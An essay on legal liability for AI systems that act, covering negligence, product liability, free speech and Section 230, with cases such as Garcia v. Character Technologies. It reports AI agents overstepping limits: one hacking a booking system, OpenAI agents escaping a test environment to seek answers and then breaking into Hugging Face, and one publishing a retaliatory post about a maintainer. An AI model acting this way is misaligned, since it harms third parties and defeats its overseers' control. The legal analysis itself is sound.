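# Legal liability for AI systems that act: product liability, negligence and free-speech protection

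## How liability works and what changes when an AI system acts

Liability law determines who pays when one party harms another. When an AI system is involved, the parties who may be liable are usually the developer (the company that trained the model or built the system), the deployer (the business or institution that put it to work) and the user (who gave it instructions or relied on what it did). If a system only produces text, someone has to read the text, believe it and act on it before it can lead to injury, so lawyers can treat it as information. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps, using tools, accounts or machines without a person approving each step. Some of its outputs are therefore actions, which a machine or another system carries out, changing something in the world without any further human decision.

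Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a case in which a user in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. That person was a third party, someone harmed by a system they neither chose nor used, and the harm came from the agent's actions rather than from bad advice.

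### What a tort claim is for

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay damages. The injured person brings the claim, rather than a prosecutor as in a criminal case, and generally has to show only that the facts are more likely true than not. The damages compensate the victim. The prospect of paying them also gives anyone in the defendant's position a reason to be careful, which lawyers call deterrence.

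Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, described liability for AI in these terms and added that it corrects market inefficiencies. For example, a developer that skips a month of tests saves money, while other people suffer the injuries that the tests would have prevented. Damages shift the cost of those injuries to the developer, which could have avoided them.

Compensation and deterrence can be pursued separately, and some proposals for AI agents do so deliberately. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), compares ordinary tort liability with two alternatives. One offers companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure, in the hope of preventing harm. The other is a no-fault fund that pays victims quickly without trying to establish blame. Such a fund could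 compensate every victim but give developers no reason to change their behavior, unless their contributions rose with the harm they caused.

Most tort law in the United States is state law that judges have developed case by case, and it varies from state to state. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a study of agents built on language models, therefore starts from the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the common rules.

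### Negligence and the other grounds of liability

Suppose a hospital patient receives ten times the right dose of a blood thinner through an infusion pump, and bleeds. The patient's lawyer can seek damages on several legal grounds.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, and the patient has to prove four things:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the patient reasonable care. A treating hospital plainly does. For a software company that never dealt with the patient, the point is more open to argument.
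- **Breach.** The defendant did less than a reasonable person or company would have done in the same position, for instance by leaving the pump without an upper limit on the dose.
- **Causation.** Without the breach the patient would not have bled, and the bleeding is close enough to the kind of danger that made the conduct careless. Another person's decision in between can sometimes break this link.
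- **Damage.** The patient suffered a real loss. A near miss gives no claim, and courts are much readier to award damages for injury to body or property than for purely financial loss.

A claim fails if any of the four elements is missing. If the patient would have bled just as badly on the right dose, the hospital owes nothing for the bleeding, even if it was reckless.

Under strict liability, a claimant must prove causation and damage but not carelessness, so a defendant can be liable even if it took every sensible precaution. In the textbook case, a contractor whose blasting cracks a neighbour's wall must pay for the damage, however carefully the crew set the charges. Axios describes a core dispute over whether developers should be strictly liable for their agents or liable only when they fail to take reasonable precautions. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told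 the outlet that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has few settled norms for judging that.

Under product liability, makers and sellers are liable for harm caused by a defective product, whether the defect is in a single unit, the whole design or the warnings. A patient injured by a defective pump can sue without having bought it. Liability is strict if the pump left the factory with a broken part. In many US states, however, a claim about design depends largely on whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is much like the test for negligence.

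Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. If a nurse carelessly mistypes a dose during a shift, the hospital pays, even if it hired, trained and supervised the nurse well. TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* reproduces a passage in which the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues for applying this idea to software. He says the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company is bound by contracts that its human agent signs in its name. But a hospital is liable for a nurse's negligence because the nurse owed the patient care and failed to give it. Software has no legal duties, so a court would first need another basis for finding that the agent had done wrong.

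An injured person can pursue more than one of these routes at once. The bleeding patient could sue the hospital for its own carelessness and for the nurse's, and sue the pump's manufacturer over the design. With an AI agent there are more possible defendants, since the model maker, the cloud provider, a company that customised the agent and the user who set the task may each have contributed to the harm.

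### From explaining a drug to running the pump

AI systems move gradually from giving information to acting. The table shows one model in a hospital and another in an industrial plant as each takes over more of the work. The times are rough estimates and would be shorter for a fast-acting drug or an unstable process.

| What the model does | Who makes the last decision | Time to catch an error | Who can be hurt |
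|---|---|---|---|
| **Explains:** tells a doctor what a drug does | The doctor, who must still choose the patient and the dose | Hours or days | Patients whom the doctor treats |
| **Explains:** tells an engineer what a valve does | The engineer | Until someone next works on the valve | Workers nearby |
| **Recommends:** proposes a dose for this patient | The doctor, who accepts or changes the figure | Minutes to hours | This patient |
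| **Recommends:** proposes a new valve setting | The operator, who enters it or declines | Minutes to hours | Workers, and neighbours if the valve holds back something toxic |
| **Enters:** puts the drug order into the hospital's system | A pharmacist or nurse, if the hospital keeps that check | Until the patient gets the drug | This patient |
| **Enters:** writes the new setting to the controller, the computer that drives the valve | No one at the time; managers granted the access earlier | Seconds before the valve moves, perhaps longer before pressure builds | Workers and neighbours |
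| **Operates:** adjusts the infusion pump | No one at the time; the hospital switched the system on and set its limits | Seconds to minutes | This patient, who may be unconscious |
| **Operates:** moves a robot arm | No one at the time; the factory owner put the robot into service | Often less than a second | Anyone within reach |

A hospital model that enters drug orders and a plant model that enters controller settings may have the same permission to "write", but they can leave very different amounts of human judgement in place. A person still has to give the drug, although a nurse may reasonably assume that a doctor approved the order. The controller carries out the new setting automatically. A legal test based only on the permission would not distinguish between the two systems.

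Recommendations are also awkward because the doctor formally decides, but may do so just by clicking to accept a figure that is already filled in. If the doctor has neither the time nor the information to disagree, the human decision is mostly a formality.

People have less chance to stop a particular mistake as an AI system moves from explanation to operation, but the size of the possible harm does not follow the same order. A robot arm can crush the worker beside it, while a bad valve setting could release gas over a whole neighbourhood, even if an operator typed it in by hand on the model's advice.

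People still make decisions when an agent controls the pump. The hospital decided to buy the system, someone chose the maximum dose, and the developer decided how much testing was enough. But they made those choices weeks or years earlier and for patients in general, and nobody decided that this patient should get this dose at this moment.

Much of the law on harmful information depends on a person having decided to act on it. When a doctor reads bad advice and prescribes based on it, the developer can argue that the doctor's judgement caused the injury. The developer loses that argument when the model runs the drug pump itself. But the patient also loses the chance to prove that a doctor was careless and make the hospital pay. Removing the human can therefore help the victim under one rule and the defendant under another. The central question about liability for AI agents is which legal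 rules depend on the human decision that no longer occurs when a system acts instead of giving information, and what courts or legislatures should put in its place.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, senior figures in and around the Trump administration relied mainly on liability to argue against new safety rules. This followed a series of incidents with AI agents, most notably the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quoted him refusing to let the government become a "liability shield"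 and holding OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

David Sacks, who was the White House AI czar until March and now chairs the president's science and technology council, took a similar position. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told the two companies to slow down if they wished and to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. The European Union is also relying on liability, but its legislature has rewritten the rules so that standalone software counts as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026.

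Bessent said the companies were asking for a liability exemption, but in the essay that set off the argument, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations between companies. Sacks understood this as a request about antitrust law. A waiver of that sort would not affect an injured patient's claim. The worry about a liability exemption did have some basis elsewhere, since OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI, as Bracken also noted.

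*The Risks of AI Specific Liability Regimes*, from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that courts should apply existing principles on negligence, fraud and discrimination equally to people and machines. Under this approach, defendants could not use "the AI did it" as a defence, but they would face no extra legal risk merely for using AI. The argument is persuasive where an AI system replaces an older tool and a person still answers for the result. It is less clear how courts would apply a rule that depends on a person's decision when no person made one.

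Legal experts share these doubts. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for the damage that rogue agents do or how careful their developers must be. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack.

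Fischer and Presta support this by citing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, which requires proof of intentional access without authorisation. That requirement is a real obstacle when an agent acts on its own, but negligence and product liability do not require intent. A company that is not liable under the hacking law could still owe damages for careless testing if a court finds that it had a duty to the victim and that tort law covers the kind of loss suffered.

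Fault can still be proved when a model is opaque. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without access to the underlying data. That inference is easy because everyone knows what a red light requires, but there is not yet an equally clear standard for how much an agent should be able to do on a hospital's network.

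The administration has wavered on how hard to press AI developers. On 9 October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers that it would not tolerate delayed notification of incidents or a failure to take responsibility. At a meeting on 12 November the task force discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, by the software company Emergent, adds that officials urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report incidents, for an initial twelve months. Leniency from a federal regulator does not by itself cancel a private claim for damages, but deterrence then depends more on people who have already been harmed and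 can afford to sue.

In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the choice between liability and regulation as the administration's allies present it. He wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, but he doesn't see that as a reason to oppose regulation, and he thinks liability is pointless without rules suited to AI. "Pointless" seems too strong, because ordinary negligence law can do a lot without any special statute. His objection is stronger for an agent that runs a pump or a valve, because a lawsuit can begin only after the injury and the courts have not yet said what care the developer owed.

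## When an AI output counts as protected speech and when it counts as a product

Defendants in US courts can try to end a lawsuit over an AI system before the court considers how careful the developer was. They can argue that the output was information, not a product, which would rule out strict product liability. They can also argue that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, protects the output, which could defeat negligence claims as well. Both arguments grew out of cases about printed matter, including one about a book on mushrooms that lawyers in the AI cases often cite.

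### A mushroom guide and an aeronautical chart

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts went foraging with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate mushrooms the book had led them to think were safe, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, Judge Sneed (1991) ruled for the publisher on every claim, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

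On product liability, Sneed held that a book's paper and print can be a product but its ideas and expression cannot. Strict liability was meant for things like tyres and insecticides, whose makers are best placed to bear the cost of defects. He accepted that it might discourage some innovation in goods, but thought it much worse to lose ideas because authors feared paying for errors that were nobody's fault. The foragers proposed a narrower rule covering only instructions for dangerous activities. Sneed rejected that too, because he saw no workable line between a book on how to exercise properly and one on how to live a good life.

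The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of what it publishes. Sneed also declined to require a warning that nobody had checked the text, since that would impose the same duty in another form. A publisher can take on the duty voluntarily, and he cited a case in which *Good Housekeeping* magazine was liable after examining a product and giving it a seal of approval.

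This part of *Winter* is narrower than its reputation suggests. Putnam published other people's words, whereas an AI developer trains the model that composes the sentences. A court could reasonably see the developer as closer to an author, and *Winter* did not decide whether the authors were liable because the foragers had not sued them.

Their best argument was that courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products. All four leading cases involved Jeppesen, which publishes charts for pilots. In *Aetna* (1981), the chart showed two views of the approach to Las Vegas at the same size, although one covered five times the distance of the other. The chart in *Saloomey* (1983) showed landing equipment that the airport did not have, and the one in *Fluor* (1985) omitted the highest ground near the landing site. The court went furthest in *Brocklesby* (1985), upholding strict liability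 even though Jeppesen had accurately drawn an approach procedure that the federal government had got wrong.

Sneed did not question these decisions. He described a chart as a highly technical tool, like a compass, and suggested that software which fails to produce the result it was designed for might be another example. He considered the encyclopedia more like a book about how to use a compass. He added that a compass can be a defective product because it leads its owner over a cliff, even if it never explodes in their hand.

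Pilots read charts just as foragers read field guides, so having a human reader was not enough to make a chart count as protected ideas rather than a product. Sneed relied on the chart's technical character. An explanation that fits the cases at least as well is that a pilot flying in cloud uses the chart as an instrument and has almost no chance to notice an error. This second explanation matters for AI recommendations that people follow without being able to check them.

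Section 19 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things count if the context of their distribution and use is sufficiently similar, but services do not. A developer can therefore argue either that its system is too unlike a tangible good or that it supplies a service.

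### How courts have treated software and apps

Sneed's remark about software was an aside and did not bind later courts. The notes to section 19 suggest borrowing a distinction from sales law, under which mass-marketed software is a good and software written for one customer is a service. Software inside a pump or a car is fairly easy to classify, since the machine is plainly a product and the code is one of its parts. Courts have disagreed mainly about software that people use on its own.

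*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) shows how a court can extend *Winter* to an algorithm. After consulting a risk score, a New Jersey court granted pretrial release to a defendant who then allegedly committed a murder. The victim's mother sued the foundation that developed the scoring system. The federal appeals court held that the system was not a product, partly because it supplied information and recommendations to a judge. A system that recommends a drug dose to a doctor looks similar, although the doctor may have far less time to consider the recommendation.

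Courts took a more detailed approach in the lawsuits over social media addiction. In 2023 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, considered whether individual functions, such as parental controls and age checks, each resembled a feature of a physical product. She declined to decide whether a whole platform was a product. In the parallel state litigation, Judge Carolyn Kuhl held in October 2023 that the platforms were not products, but she let a negligence claim go ahead. She rejected the companies' defences under the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Meta later raised Section 230 again, and Kuhl (2026) referred the company back to her earlier ruling. After a jury trial, the court again separated liability for content from liability for design, according to *What the Social Media Addiction Cases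 Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, a summary by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner.

Kuhl's ruling shows that liability does not depend entirely on whether software is a "product". A plaintiff who loses on that point loses strict liability, but can still try to prove that the company designed its software carelessly. The classification matters more when there is no evidence of carelessness, and it will matter less under the EU's new rules on software.

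### Why damages raise a free-speech question

The First Amendment restricts the government, but it can also limit lawsuits between private parties, because a state exercises its power when its courts apply its tort law. The Supreme Court held this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), after an Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over an advertisement that contained factual errors. The Court also worried about a chilling effect, in which fear of ruinous damages leads people to withhold true and useful statements as well as false ones.

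*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) applies this reasoning to chatbots. Tyler Tone, who works for the free-speech group FIRE (the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression), argues that the chilling effect is stronger for a developer than for a newspaper, because a developer can't read every sentence before it goes out, as editors can. A developer worried about lawsuits would have to use broad restrictions, such as making its model refuse whole subjects. Tone expects the first losses to include everyday practical help, like identifying a cavity or choosing chemicals to clean a bathroom.

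A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so anyone who argues that its output is protected speech has to say whose rights are at stake. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024), Eugene Volokh points to developers and users. Developers shape what their models write by choosing training data and fine-tuning the results, much as a publisher sets a newspaper's direction. Users have a right to receive information, and they also use AI to prepare their own speech. Volokh had set out much the same view with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson in 2023.

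The claim based on developers' rights is the weakest of these. A company that sells a general-purpose model does not intend most of the messages the model produces. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about content moderation, four Supreme Court justices wondered whether decisions made by AI are as expressive as human ones. Volokh himself thinks listeners' rights are the stronger basis for protection. Christian Dobson Santiago supports this view in *The Listener's First Amendment* by citing *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which Americans successfully challenged a law that obstructed delivery of foreign communist propaganda. The readers won on the basis of their own rights, whether or not the foreign governments that sent the material had any.

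Even if AI output is speech, its developer can still be liable. Free-speech protection does not cover defamation, true threats or incitement to crime. For other speech, *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) explains that much depends on what the law targets. If a rule targets the message, the government must show that the rule is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and few rules survive that test. A rule that restricts speech only incidentally, such as a privacy requirement, is much more likely to be upheld.

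A long line of cases supports Tone's position. Courts rejected claims that blamed suicides on the game *Dungeons & Dragons* and on an Ozzy Osbourne song. A family that sued Netflix over the series *13 Reasons Why* tried to focus its claim on the recommendation algorithm instead of the programme. The judge dismissed the case, observing that "Without the content, there would be no claim."

He also compares a chatbot to a stranger whose advice an adult is free to ignore. He relies on a 1959 Pennsylvania case in which a man drowned after a coal operator taunted him into jumping into a water-filled trench. The court held that the operator was not liable, because an adult with all his faculties can judge such talk for himself. That reasoning does not easily extend to a 14-year-old, or to a bystander who never saw the advice. The comparison to a stranger also fits poorly when a system has talked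 to someone every day for months and adapts its replies to what they have told it.

Tone, one of the firmer defenders of AI speech, accepts that its protection has limits. Courts have allowed claims over a "gun for hire" advertisement and a detailed manual for contract killers, and he acknowledges that plaintiffs can argue that a chatbot coached its user through a crime. He also accepts that the First Amendment may offer less protection when a lawsuit is about what an AI system does. His example is the Hugging Face intrusion, which began when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment to look for the test's answers. He is therefore willing to leave agents' actions to ordinary tort law. The disagreement is about chatbots, and about where to draw the line when the same model both talks and acts.

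### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, was the first major test of these arguments. He had spent months in intimate and sexualised conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters, with a chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, he died moments after telling the chatbot that he would "come home right now" (Brittain, 2025).

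The lawsuit focused on how the company had built the app. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) accused the companies of designing chatbots to blur the line between human and machine, exploit adolescents' emotional vulnerabilities and keep them online as long as possible. In the suit, she also criticised the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems. She sued Google too, because the underlying model originated there and Google supplied technology and cloud services.

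Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. According to slides in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that the First Amendment bars tort claims of this kind against media and technology companies, and that Character.AI is a service. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal trial court in Florida let most of the case proceed.

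Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why words generated by a language model qualify. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, and she left herself free to reach a different view once the evidence was in.

Conway ruled more definitely on product liability, holding that Character.AI was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She put the missing age checks and reporting tools in the first category. She also held that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Conway allowed the claims for failure to warn, deceptive marketing and unjust enrichment to proceed,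 but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, finding that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough.

Google remained in the case as the alleged maker of a component. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that this could make any company that licenses a model strictly liable for what other firms build with it. That may overstate the ruling, since Garcia alleged that Google had also played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Still, companies that sell a model and have no say in the finished agent have reason for concern.

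Eric Goldman, a law professor, found the speech ruling plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. He is persuasive on that narrow point. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* made a similar argument in June 2025 and urged immediate review by a higher court. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project announced that the First Amendment did not apply and that the language model was a product. Conway had held neither, because she had postponed the First Amendment question and limited her product ruling to defects in the app.

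The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. It remains one trial judge's view of untested allegations. Other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

Its lasting contribution is the distinction between the app and the ideas expressed in it, but critics say this distinction cannot work. Goldman argues that app design is itself expression and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it communicates. Lyons thinks that Garcia's claim was about content, whatever her lawyers called it, because all the alleged harm came from the chatbot's words. He compares her claim with the one in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected people who had picketed a soldier's funeral with hateful signs, even though they were sued for emotional distress.

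The criticism is right about some design claims and wrong about others. An engineer can describe and fix a defect such as a missing age check without knowing what the chatbot will talk about. Goldman thought the First Amendment flatly prohibits compulsory age checks, but a month after he wrote, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites. A complaint that the system used manipulative and intimate language, however, is about what it said, as Dobson Santiago, who supports design claims in principle, concedes. Unlike a missing blade guard on a lawnmower, the defect in a chatbot built to hold a lonely teenager's attention consists of its words.

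### *Raine* and the other suits against OpenAI

The same dispute is now before a California state court. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after the death of their son Adam, who was 16 and had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The negligence claims give the parents a fallback if the judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

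In February 2026 the court brought *Raine* and eleven other cases together. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 cases by December, and that whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question.

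The newest complaint in the group mixes claims about function with claims about content. The father of a 15-year-old alleges that ChatGPT produced dark philosophical statements and romanticised death. Those are objections to its words. He also alleges that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services. This is closer to alleging a missing safety feature, although the feature would have to respond to what the boy wrote.

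Other courts have so far ruled mostly on procedure. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused because the parallel state cases would not resolve every claim. His decision therefore has little bearing on free speech. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company. She never used ChatGPT herself, so the idea that people can judge advice for themselves does not explain why she should bear the loss.

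A court order from April 2026 shows what listeners' rights could mean in practice. At the request of a woman suing as Jane Doe, the court told OpenAI to cut off a mentally ill and dangerous user's access to ChatGPT for three weeks. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) points out that the user was not a party to the case and could not assert his own free-speech rights, and asks whether a court could do the same with someone's Gmail account. An order to stop an AI agent from controlling a pump would pose much less of a free-speech problem, because it would not prevent anyone from reading or writing.

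Eight state attorneys general also filed coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

### Section 230 and text that a company's own model wrote

Internet companies have long relied on a simpler defence, Section 230. This law, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta.

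Volokh argues that generated text does not fit, because the company's own program composes it. The statute also defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, so a developer still counts as one even though a user typed the prompt. Volokh rejects the possible defense that a model only recombines what other people wrote, because human writers also arrange words they found elsewhere. He allows that a service that only quotes an existing website, as a search engine does with a short extract, is in a different position.

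In March 2026 a federal court in California applied similar reasoning to advertising in *Bouck v. Meta*. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter write that, if other courts agree, platforms may lose Section 230 protection for ads their own generative tools produce. Section 230 seems even less relevant to actions, such as an agent deleting a database, because the owner's complaint has nothing to do with publishing. In *A.M. v. Omegle.com* (2022), a court held that Section 230 did not bar a claim against a service that randomly paired children with adults for online chats, because the alleged defect was in the matching.

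Developers' two defences are also in some tension. A company claiming a publisher's constitutional rights has to say that the output is in some sense its own speech, but to use Section 230 it has to say that the words came from someone else. Goldman suggests that Character Technologies relied on its users' rights partly to avoid taking a position on who the publisher was.

Defamation cases require courts to consider whether an AI output is someone's speech, because a claimant must identify someone who made a false and damaging statement. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had invented a story that a radio host was an embezzler. OpenAI won in May 2025, but the Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation rules, finding no defamatory meaning on the facts, no proof of fault and no recoverable damages. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let a comparable case proceed, in which the activist Robby Starbuck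 says that Google's Bard chatbot falsely linked him to sexual assault and to a white supremacist (Claims Journal, 2026). Standard disclaimers that AI makes mistakes give the companies little protection because, as Volokh notes, a user may agree to such terms but the person being defamed has not.

German law makes it easier to stop false output, because a claimant can obtain an injunction without proving fault, although damages generally require it. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. An injunction does not compensate the victim, but it avoids the risk of ruinous damages that worried the US Supreme Court in *Sullivan*.

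### Understanding and execution

A developer could try to extend these free-speech arguments to agents by pointing out that agents also produce text. To operate a drug pump, for example, a language model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and supplies values, such as "set infusion rate" and "50 millilitres per hour". Ordinary software then carries out the instruction. If all text were protected speech, this instruction to the pump would be protected too.

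A better test is how the output leads to the injury. The reasons for protecting speech apply when the harm depends on a person understanding the words and being persuaded by them, but mostly do not apply when a machine carries out the instruction. Suppose a model displays "50 millilitres per hour" on a screen, and a nurse considers the figure and adopts it. Now suppose the model sends the same characters directly to an infusion pump. In the second case, nobody learns anything from the message or has a chance to disagree with it, and awarding damages does not stop anyone from hearing an idea.

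This fits the justifications that Volokh and Tone give. Volokh's strongest argument depends on there being a listener, and a pump doesn't listen. Tone relies on people's ability to weigh advice and reject it, but here no person does that. It also fits an earlier decision about software, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The appeals court accepted that computer code is speech, but applied a less demanding test to a law against code that unlocks DVDs because the law was aimed at what the code did.

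Under the test, the model's commands in the Hugging Face intrusion are clearly not protected speech. The commands were text, and some might interest a security researcher who read them later, but the intrusion happened because other companies' computers executed them. This would be true even if the developer described its training choices as expressive.

Some outputs are harder to classify. An agent may send a message that another company's AI reads and acts on, with no person involved. This should count as execution, whether or not the second system understood the message, because there is no human listener whose rights a court could protect. If an agent writes code and a programmer runs it unread, the programmer has made a decision, but not one based on the ideas in the code. An agent that tricks an employee into revealing a password harms the company through that employee's understanding,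 but courts can still impose liability because fraud has never been protected speech.

The chart cases suggest that the test is incomplete. A pilot reads the chart and acts on it, yet courts still called it a product. An output therefore falls outside *Winter* if a machine executes it, but it can also fall outside when a person reads it first. A dose that a doctor accepts with one click could likewise count as a product if the doctor has no practical way to check it. *Rodgers* supports the opposite conclusion, and a developer would certainly cite it. Whether the charts or *Rodgers* is the better comparison depends on how much the person could really judge, which lawyers can prove with evidence of how much time the person had and what was on the screen.

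Even if a developer cannot use the speech defence, an injured patient would still have to prove a defect or carelessness. The test only prevents the developer from ending the lawsuit with a free-speech argument developed for books.

### An agent that published an attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post that fits both categories, speech and product. The agent had submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the Python programming language, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, had rejected it. The agent then looked into his background and wrote the post, which accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. The agent's anonymous operator later said that he had neither told it to write the post nor reviewed it.

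The test puts Shambaugh's main complaint on the speech side, even though no person decided to speak, because the post could damage his reputation only if people read it and believed it. Publishing the post was still an action in the ordinary sense, since the agent sent a command and a website carried it out without any person's approval.

Defamation law would then govern the claim, and it would probably give him limited help. An accusation of prejudice is usually treated as opinion, and courts do not award damages for opinions. He would have a stronger claim over a false statement about what he had done. As a private individual he might need to prove only negligence, while a public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. Neither standard is easy to apply to an operator who had not seen the post. Volokh suggests that a company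 can become liable for repeating a falsehood after being told of the error, but with a single blog post, most of the harm happens before anyone can give that warning.

A negligence claim against the operator looks more promising, because a person chose to let the agent publish without supervision. Volokh also thinks defamation lawyers could borrow from product liability and argue that a developer should have adopted a reasonable alternative design. One such design could require someone to approve each post before publication. That requirement would apply whatever the post was about, so it looks more like the age check missing in Garcia than like a ban on a particular message.

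However, Shambaugh could not use that argument to avoid the limits of defamation law. If he sought damages for injury to his reputation, a court would have to decide what the post meant and whether it was false, a point Lyons draws from *Snyder*. Section 230 would probably protect the company that hosted the blog, since somebody else supplied the text. It is less clear whether the operator could use the same defence by saying that the words came from the model's developer, because the operator and the developer may both have been responsible "in part" for creating them.

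If the agent had instead retaliated by deleting the library's files, the project could sue over the damage without proving that anyone had read or believed anything. But if every factual statement in a vicious post is true, Shambaugh has no defamation claim, whether a person wrote it or an agent published it without being asked.

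## Negligence: what care is owed when an agent can act

Ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current US law, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, but doesn't have to prove that software is a product or that an agent meant to do anything. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face raises difficulties for every part of such a claim, partly because it happened during a test rather than after a sale.

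Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own and had escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluation group METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated the intrusion and about 700 had carried it out.

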